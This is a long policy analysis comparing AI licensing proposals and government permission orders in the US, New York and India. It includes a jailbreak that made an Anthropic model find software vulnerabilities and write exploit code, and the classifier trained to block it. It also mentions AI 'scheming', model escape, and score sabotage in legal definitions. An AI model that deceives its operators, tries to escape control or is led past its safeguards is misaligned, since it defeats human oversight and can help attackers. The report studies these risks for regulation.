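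### From a draft framework to a bill

A year after the announcement, the framework was still a draft. At a hearing in September 2024, Blumenthal again listed licensing first among its principles. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, hoped it would become law. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, praised its independent oversight body and transparency requirements, but in his opening statement he asked for third-party testing and didn't mention licenses, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, recommended six first steps, which included audits, whistleblower protections and research on measurement but not licensing.

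Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill is closer to what Saunders and Toner had asked for than to the framework. It covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden's executive order had used. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Energy would have to set up a program to test these systems. The department has experience with classified work because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

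The testers would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's list includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. It also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets, which no laboratory test can measure well. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it covers any behavior contrary to a system's instructions, even a customer-service chatbot making a joke after its operator told it not to.

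The bill's list of adverse incidents doesn't include persuading the public. Deception counts as scheming only when a system deceives its own designers or operators, so a model that misled a million voters as its operator intended would not be scheming under the bill. It might not count as an adverse incident unless a tester treated it as an erosion of civil liberties or as an adversary using the model as a weapon.

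### A bar on deployment without a pass mark

Developers would have to take part in the program and give the Energy Department whatever it needs on request, which may include a system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without doing both. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing the weights. A company that breaks these rules would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A year at the minimum rate comes to $365 million, several times Heim and Koessler's estimate of what it costs to train a model at the threshold.

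The duties begin before training, because the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run. They also apply to companies that "substantially modify" a covered system, so they might cover a startup that retrains a very large open model. The bill doesn't define a substantial modification.

The bill does not require any system to pass a test. A developer could join the program during training and hand over the weights when the department asks. If the department found that the model can break into hospital networks, it would give the developer a formal report with recommended safeguards. The developer could then release the model the next day without any of those safeguards and not violate the bill. On this reading, the bill requires testing, backed by a heavy fine, but does not require a license.

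The department might still be able to delay a release. The bill doesn't specify when a developer has finished participating, and it sets no deadline for the tests, whereas the 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days. To hold up a worrying model, the department could keep asking for more material, and the developer wouldn't be complying until it supplied it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, concluded that the bill doesn't let the department regulate developers or their systems but would still be a "de facto regulatory scheme", certain to grow into active regulation.

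Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing, and update it every year. The plan would also cover monitoring computing hardware and adapting the rules as algorithms become more efficient. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, the program would propose ways to manage it, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This sequence partly answers Guha and colleagues, because the government would learn to measure the risks before deciding whether to license anything. But the first plan would be due only about nine months after the program had to start, and the bill provides no new money.

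### The two criteria compared

| | 2023 framework | 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models, and models used in high-risk situations | Any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Authority | New independent oversight body | Department of Energy |
| Developer's main duty | Hold a license and maintain four safety programs | Join the testing program and supply code, data and weights on request |
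| Refusal of a dangerous model | Not specified | No power to refuse because of test results |
| Changes to the criterion | Not specified | The Energy Secretary proposes them and Congress must enact them |

The new criterion is far more precise, but it excludes both of the framework's examples, GPT-4 and facial recognition. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Facial recognition systems need only a tiny fraction of that, so a company could sell one to every police force in the country and have no duties under the bill.

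The bill's compute threshold, like any fixed one, would cover more models each year but miss a dangerous model that a developer had distilled or trained more efficiently. The Energy Secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted it into law. This requirement guards against what Anderljung and colleagues called regulatory creep, but it also makes correcting the definition almost as hard as passing the bill.

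The bill's wording makes its training threshold uncertain. It defines "computing power" as the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI, but covers a system only if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A court would probably ignore the reference to running a model. The bill doesn't specify whether to count reinforcement learning or the compute used to generate training data with another model. For a system like Grok 4, the answer could determine whether the bill applies.

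### The bill's prospects in late 2026

Neither house has passed the bill. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a member of the committee, had become a cosponsor in March. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her support might be enough for the committee to consider the bill, but that the AI industry's opposition could still stop it. Another tracker, The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists hearings in the Senate's Homeland Security committee. That may refer to a hearing on September 30, 2026, where Hawley spoke about AI agents that hack into computers.

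AI agents' attacks on outside systems gave the sponsors a new argument. In mid-September, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also warned publicly about the companies' products, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

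Hawley has returned to liability, the remedy he preferred in May 2023. This autumn he and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, he also rejected any role for AI companies in writing the regulations.

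The 2025 bill will expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027, unless it passes first. Democrats will then control the Senate, and their leaders have promised comprehensive AI legislation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee has had the bill since 2025, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. If the bill expires, Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce it and could change its criterion.

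## Two full licensing statutes drafted in New York and Washington

Two other proposals contained a full licensing criterion, unlike the senators' one-page framework. Clyde Vanel, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, introduced the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, bill A8195, in October 2023. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington research and advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, released the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024 as a model for Congress to use in whole or in part. Neither became law. New York's bill would require a license for almost any AI that could seriously hurt someone, even emotionally, while CAIP's would require permits only for models at the frontier or with capabilities that could pose "major security risks".

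### New York's definition of high risk

The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2023) defines an advanced system as software that "autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence". An advanced system is high-risk and needs a license if it "possesses capabilities that can cause significant harm" to people's liberty or to their emotional, psychological, financial, physical or privacy interests. It is also high-risk if it has significant implications for governance, infrastructure or the environment.

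As in Altman's sentence about influence, the word "can" makes the definition very broad. An email filter, for example, can hide a final demand for payment and cause someone to lose their home. The main limit is the word "significant", which the bill doesn't define. A regulator judging emotional harm wouldn't even have a score like those from persuasion experiments.

Ten kinds of system would always count as high-risk:

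- systems that cause material harm to people, wildlife or the environment
- health care systems, including those that diagnose patients or store their records
- vehicles and aircraft that could endanger people or the environment if they malfunction
- psychological profiling for targeted advertising, predicting behavior or manipulating users' experiences
- critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity
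- financial systems, such as stock trading and credit scoring
- systems that assist or replace human decisions in any government agency, court or legislature
- advanced surveillance
- autonomous weapons
- systems that interpret brain activity

The item on profiling comes closest to an influence criterion. It would cover many advertising networks and social media feeds, however weak their effect on users. But it wouldn't cover a chatbot that persuades everyone with the same stream of facts, a method that worked much better than personalization in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. That chatbot would need a license only if it met the general definition.

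The list applies to systems "designed to" do these things, "on purpose or without purpose". The two phrases are hard to reconcile. A general chatbot that patients ask about their symptoms is probably a health care system if purpose doesn't matter, but not if design matters most. The item on government is broad on either reading, since it could cover a translation tool that helps a parks department decide how to answer letters.

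### New York's license and its bans

New York's secretary of state would issue the licenses, with advice from a council of state officials and four people from the AI industry. The secretary could refuse a license if the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" didn't "command the confidence of the community". New York uses similar language for licensing moneylenders, where the main worry is dishonesty. This standard is much less useful for dealing with an honest company that has a dangerous model. The bill doesn't require a system to pass any safety test.

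The secretary could review a licensed system's source code and results and make binding recommendations, based partly on an ethical code under which AI systems should "not unduly influence or manipulate individuals' behavior or decisions". Influence is therefore a reason to correct a system, although the bill doesn't explain how much influence is undue.

Except for autonomous weapons, the license covers operating a system, not developing it. The bill is unclear about when developers must apply. One section requires them to apply once a system is in active use, but the next forbids operating a high-risk system without a license.

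Companies would need written consent to add features or change how a licensed system makes decisions. The secretary would have 30 business days to respond, plus an extension of up to 30 more, and a request would count as approved if the secretary didn't respond in time. Reviewing a complete rewrite could take 180 business days before any extension. Minor updates would be exempt. The bill defines all these changes as changes to source code, but a language model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, so a company might thoroughly retrain a chatbot and argue that it hadn't changed the source code.

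Each operator would also need an ethics board of at least five people, none of them its officers or directors. Every year the board would have to report on all possible uses of the system, "whether likely or unlikely". Nobody could list every possible use of a general-purpose model, yet a board member who misrepresented the risks could go to jail for six months.

For publicly available code, the bill treats the hosting platform as the operator. A site such as Hugging Face could therefore need licenses for high-risk systems that other people uploaded. Developers would commit a felony if they deliberately let high-risk source code spread beyond anyone's control without the secretary's written permission.

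The bill also bans five kinds of system outright:

- systems that use subliminal techniques to distort behavior in harmful ways, or exploit a vulnerable group to similar ends
- systems that inflict physical or emotional harm without a valid law enforcement or self-defense purpose
- systems that predict what people will do and react in ways that unjustifiably damage their interests
- systems that obtain or share sensitive data in violation of privacy, security or hacking laws
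- autonomous weapons without meaningful human control

Autonomous weapons are on both lists, so a private company could license few, if any, of them. The state could still authorize banned systems for its own use or under its continuous oversight, after a public hearing.

### CAIP's tiers of concern

CAIP first posted its model law in March 2024. *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) notes that the law corresponded to part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI. The law would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, headed by a presidential appointee subject to Senate confirmation. Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, *RTFB* (2024), quotes and summarizes the law's four tiers.

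| Tier | Systems covered | Developer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Initially, those trained with less than 10²⁴ operations | None |
| Medium concern | Initially, those trained with at least 10²⁴ operations that don't belong in a higher tier | Register the training plan and test every month |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities "at or very near the frontier" | Get permits |
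| Extremely high concern | The agency would define these within 12 months | The agency would write rules for deploying them within 30 months |

The compute threshold between low and medium concern is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of the one in Biden's executive order. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of that size would cost about $700,000, so many small companies could cross the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times as much compute. Mowshowitz thought the threshold was too low, but a company that crosses it doesn't need permission unless its model belongs in a higher tier.

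A medium-concern model becomes high-concern if it scores 80% on any of the law's listed benchmarks, and the developer must then report the result and stop training. This performance test partly corrects the compute test by catching models that are unusually capable for their compute, though not those below 10²⁴. But a score of 80% means different things on different tests. OpenAI's levels for its four tests of biological laboratory knowledge range from 31% to 80%.

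The monthly tests also give developers a reason to make a model score badly. Intentionally sabotaging a score would be a misdemeanor under the model law. Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony, because it amounts to lying on an application.

### Permits and the fast track

A high-concern system would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights, and deployment. Each permit would cover particular equipment or a particular model, and a substantial change would require a new application. A grandfather clause would give existing systems some protection.

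| Permit | What the agency would consider |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Checks on customers' identities, cybersecurity and protection against theft |
| Training | The intended capabilities and why they are safe, a theory predicting how they will develop, a compute budget, and plans to stop if the predictions fail or the model tries to escape |
| Model weights | Who has access, how well the developer prevents theft and how dangerous the weights are |
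| Deployment | Evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended, along with plans for monitoring it and shutting it down, and the risk that it will help with weapons or copy itself |

The agency would also consider the applicant's insurance, plans for detecting incidents, record of forecasting capabilities, resources and reputation. Panels of three randomly chosen officials would score each application within 60 days, with help from technical experts. A rejected applicant could go to an appeals board and then to court.

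Mowshowitz liked many of the factors but not adding up points, because a company could spend heavily on preparing a system without knowing what score it needed. He also worried that judging reputation would let officials favor insiders or punish companies they disliked. He would make more of the factors firm requirements.

Open models would have particular difficulty getting a license, even though the law directs the agency to weigh their benefits as well as their risks and forbids automatic decisions. Mowshowitz counted eight deployment factors and concluded that a model with published weights would fail five of them, including monitoring and shutdown. He thought this was the right result for models that really are dangerous.

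Developers of apparently harmless systems could use a fast track with a form of less than two pages. The draft's examples are self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, mineral exploration, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. These developers would still have to apply, although a system in the low tier wouldn't need a permit anyway.

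These examples are defined by use, though the tiers depend on compute and capability. Mowshowitz objected that a dangerous model doesn't become safe because someone plans to use it for recommendations. The two texts also treat influence differently. CAIP's law would fast-track recommendation engines, but New York's would require a full license for one that profiles users psychologically to target advertising.

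### Emergency powers and penalties

Under the model law, the president could declare an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security. Extending the emergency would require Congress to act. The government could suspend permits, demand safety precautions, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or order a general moratorium on frontier AI. It could also take other actions "consistent with this statutory scheme" against an imminent major security risk.

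Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers but thought a president needed some way to stop a dangerous project immediately. New York's more limited bill would let the secretary suspend a license for up to 30 days without a hearing, for example if there were a substantial risk of public harm, but it includes no power to halt the whole industry.

Under CAIP's draft, someone who trained a model after the agency refused a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that this could make it safer never to apply than to apply and be refused.

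### Three systems under the two laws

Consider three invented systems:

- a general chatbot as capable as today's leading models, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations
- a companion app that forms emotional bonds with its users, built on Llama-3 8B, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations by the standard formula
- a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, trained with 10²⁰ operations

| System | New York | Deciding words | CAIP | Deciding words |
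|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | License | "capabilities that can cause significant harm" | Permits | "at or very near the frontier" |
| Companion app | License | "emotional, psychological" | None | "less than 10^24 FLOP" |
| X-ray model | License | "diagnosis" | None | "less than 10^24 FLOP" |

The chatbot would need permission under both drafts, but for different reasons. New York's would require a license because the chatbot could seriously harm someone, so a much weaker chatbot would need one too. Under CAIP's, a new chatbot could later drop to a lower tier as more advanced systems appeared, unless it had a dangerous capability or scored too high on a benchmark.

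New York could easily justify licensing the companion app after the lawsuit over the 14-year-old who killed himself. But the bill might ban the app instead, because the bill's prohibition on inflicting emotional harm applies "whether or not it is the system's main function". If a user became distraught when the companion ended their relationship, a prosecutor could argue that the app had inflicted the harm. The bill sets no threshold for how much harm makes an app a banned system rather than a licensed one.

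CAIP's law would not regulate the same app. If the company built it on the large chatbot instead, the chatbot's developer would need a deployment permit for a specific set of users. Offering the chatbot to lonely teenagers might count as a substantial change to that set and require a new permit. The agency would look mainly for catastrophic risks, so it might approve the change without considering emotional dependence.

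The X-ray model would need a New York license because the bill names diagnosis and doesn't exempt products the FDA has already reviewed. Under CAIP's law, a medical model would need permits only if it became a high-concern system. Its developer could then ask for the fast track, although the fast track's examples don't include medical diagnosis.

The two laws would also treat a small model that designs toxic molecules differently. New York's would require a license because the model can cause material harm to people. CAIP's would initially put the model in the low tier because it was trained with little compute, even though CAIP exists to prevent disasters of this kind.

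The phrase "final training run" in CAIP's compute test could also create a loophole. A company might train a large open model further with a small amount of compute and argue that only its own run counts. Unless the agency rejected that argument, a powerful model could move into the low tier.

### Responses to the two texts

New York's bill seems to have drawn little published comment. Three other Assembly members signed on, two of them as cosponsors, but it had no companion bill in the state Senate, according to the New York State Assembly's *A08195 Summary*. *Comments*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, lists it as dead after the Assembly referred it to the Science and Technology Committee again in January 2024. Lawmakers reintroduced it as A3356, and Legilist's *A 3356* shows that bill still in the same committee, with its latest action in January 2026.

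New York legislators chose a lighter approach in June 2025, when they passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), it sets transparency standards for frontier models. It doesn't license companion apps or medical software.

One general criticism of use-based rules applies to A8195. In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such rules can burden developers as much as model-based rules do, because compliance costs discourage customers from using AI. They also criticize model-based rules, since powerful systems now combine several models with other software. That is a problem for CAIP's law, which classifies systems by the compute used in a single training run.

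CAIP's law drew a quick and mostly hostile response from free-market commentators. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said it was an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called it the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career. The commentator Jeremiah Johnson thought such a badly made proposal would hurt the cause of AI regulation. Mowshowitz, who reported these reactions, disagreed with Johnson. He had asked an acquaintance with political experience to read the law, and the acquaintance found it professionally drafted but thought an existing agency should run the licensing system.

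Duffield's objection is strongest where officials have the most discretion. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that gave a mayor almost unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper racks on public property. A court that treated model weights or AI output as speech could object to CAIP's "reputation" factor on the same ground. New York's test of community confidence is even vaguer, and A8195 sets no deadline for deciding a first application, whereas CAIP set a deadline and allowed appeals to the courts.

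Chilson focused on the agency's power to make rules. After Congress rejects a rule, a federal agency normally can't reissue it in substantially the same form. CAIP's law would treat a rule as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by 20%. If Congress rejected a compute threshold of 5 × 10²³ operations, the agency could reissue the rule with a threshold of 4 × 10²³, and Congress would have to reject it again. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson about this provision and wanted to delete it.

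The law would also let urgent rules take effect without the usual delay and make it harder for courts to overturn rules that tighten its definitions. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, objected to a clause asking courts to amend any unconstitutional part if striking it down would leave the law ineffective. He read it as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz defended the clause as an attempt to preserve the law's purpose, but US courts are generally reluctant to rewrite statutes.

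Supporters of AI safety rules had different complaints. Mowshowitz considered the proposal serious and thoughtful, though sometimes too strict and too vague about what applicants must do. Jules Robins, who read the law at Mowshowitz's request, would have been thrilled to see something like it pass, but thought it relied heavily on officials who believed in its purpose. He also saw two gaps: developers might train a frontier model across scattered computers, and a model built for a narrow task could gain broad abilities.

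Detailed responses to either draft from industry groups and legal scholars are hard to find. The closest legal analysis is *Governing AI R&D* (2025), which examines limits on AI models in general. It predicts challenges under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law, but concludes that lawmakers can regulate effectively if they prepare for them.

Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), defended the law in the center's *Release* (2024) by arguing that private companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the risk. In an online discussion of CAIP's model legislation, one of the drafters answered a critic who thought the definitions would become outdated by pointing to a passage about keeping up with technical changes such as more efficient algorithms.

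No member of Congress had sponsored the draft when CAIP released it, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a forum post. CAIP published a revised model law in April 2025. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the group admitted the new version was "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but called it roughly the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". It also offered to help any congressional office that wanted to adopt only a small part.

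## Permission required by government order in India and the United States

The New York and CAIP drafts spelled out licensing systems in detail, but neither became law. India and the United States each required permission for AI models without passing a licensing law. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) did so in March 2024 through an advisory to internet platforms, and the US Commerce Department did so in June 2026 through a private letter to Anthropic under export-control law. Each government dropped its requirement within three weeks.

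### India's advisory of March 1, 2024

The ministry issued the advisory a few weeks before a national election. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) traces it to an answer Google's Gemini chatbot gave when a journalist asked about the prime minister. The ministry had also warned platforms in December 2023 about deepfakes.

MeitY's two-page advisory *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) applied to all "intermediaries or platforms", meaning services that carry other people's content. They could offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI to users on the "Indian Internet" only with "explicit permission of the Government of India", and had to label its output as possibly wrong. They also could not permit any bias or discrimination, or any threat to the integrity of elections, through AI or otherwise. The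 advisory took effect immediately. MeitY gave platforms 15 days to report what they had done and warned of prosecution.

The ministry presented these requirements as part of the "due diligence" that platforms owe under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and a set of rules from 2021. A platform that exercises due diligence is generally not liable for what its users post. But the Act doesn't mention licensing AI models, and IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that advisories aren't binding rules under Indian law. A legal analysis on Mondaq questioned whether the ministry could issue advisories on AI governance. Even so, a platform that ignored the advisory risked having to argue in court that it was still protected from liability.

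The advisory named no office to apply to, no test to pass and no deadline for an answer. According to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models*, developers might have had to demonstrate a product or stress-test it after applying. Startups called the advisory backward-looking. IPRMENTLAW (2024) reports that Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it a travesty.

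Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, then said that only large platforms needed permission, not startups. The advisory contained no such exemption, and he didn't define either group. A startup's chatbot can have millions of users, and a large platform may offer a model that a startup built.

On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory. Platforms no longer had to get approval or send a report, but they still had to label unreliable AI, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*. The ministry reportedly sent the new version to eight large services. Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight* lists them as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat.

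*The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) called the first version a "rushed foray into AI regulation". *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) saw the quick withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. Both have a point, because the ministry didn't need parliament's approval. That let it correct its mistake in two weeks, but it also meant that nobody had to examine the definition before it took effect.

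### Why "unreliable" failed as a criterion

The advisory required labels about the "possible and inherent fallibility" of AI output. If fallibility is inherent, every language model is unreliable and needs permission. To cover fewer models, the ministry would have had to set an acceptable error rate and choose the questions for measuring it. A chatbot that is right 99% of the time makes 10,000 mistakes per million answers. That error rate may be acceptable for recipes but not for drug doses, so whether a model counts as reliable also depends on its use.

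"Under-testing" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a company is still testing its product, and the company might then avoid the rule by removing the word "beta" from its website. It could also mean that the company hasn't tested the product enough, but then somebody has to specify how much is enough. Either way, a company that applied for permission would be admitting that its product was unfinished or faulty, which gave it a reason not to apply.

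The criterion also didn't match the complaint behind it. Whether a chatbot has described a politician fairly is partly a matter of opinion, and an official who calls the description "unreliable" may just dislike it. China's filing rule has a similar problem, though China at least publishes pass marks for its content tests.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

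Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without an "individually-validated license", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg report. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

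Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

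Lutnick cited the second risk, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He identified who might misuse the models but not which capability made them dangerous. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that officials had described their evidence only orally. The company understood their concern to be that a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, made Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities.

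### What changed before access returned

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

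Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others can check it by giving the same task to the same models. If it is right, the Amazon report didn't show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. The government could still have had a reason to act. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. A broader jailbreak might have given any Fable user those abilities, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of dangerous request.

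On June 26 a second letter permitted access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick saying talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

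In his letter lifting the controls, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. Anthropic separately promised to give the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to let it test their safeguards.

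Commerce published no capability threshold, test score or required level of safeguards, so another developer couldn't tell what would bring a similar letter or what would end the restriction. Anthropic wrote that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
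- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could obtain it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score higher on the last, because Anthropic said the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A regulator would still have to decide how to combine the scores and what total justifies withdrawing a model.

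### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order depended on treating a foreigner's conversation with a chatbot as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can legally count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that nothing is released to a Fable user, who sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code.

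The department's precedents support this objection. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude that version.

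The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that a model's individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item, such as a restricted weapon component. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and didn't identify any such items.

The two legal grounds also fit poorly with the scope of the ban. A rule about military intelligence in particular countries doesn't obviously justify stopping a Canadian lawyer from using Fable 5. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The firm noted that Commerce could instead identify the technical features that worried it and then publish a control in a holding category for newly restricted items. Other developers could then check their models against those features.

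### Responses from Congress and other developers

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all by one standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what the criteria were for restoring access and who would decide.

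Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but he said "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same process. So imposing the requirement took less consultation than deciding an application under it. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

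Representative Pramila Jayapal worried about ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. An earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic made the secrecy more troubling. According to Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'*, the Pentagon canceled a $200 million deal with Anthropic earlier in 2026 and labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. Nothing in the public record shows that this dispute led to the June letter, but outsiders can't easily rule it out because the government hasn't published its reasons. Some AI bills introduced in 2026 would limit such orders.

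OpenAI is not known to have received an order, but at the government's request it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In 2023 he had proposed an agency to license developers, but he hadn't suggested that it choose who could use their models.

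Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That is plausible, since no developer is known to have made a model that nobody can jailbreak.

### The executive order and voluntary testing

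President Trump signed an order on frontier models ten days before the letter to Anthropic. He had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

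*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early. The last provision covers the practice Altman criticized.

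This is a capability criterion, but it is secret. Secrecy may keep developers from training models to score just below the threshold, and it keeps attackers from learning which abilities worry the NSA. But it also keeps Congress and the public from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The order's tests cover only cyberattack, so they wouldn't identify a model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology.

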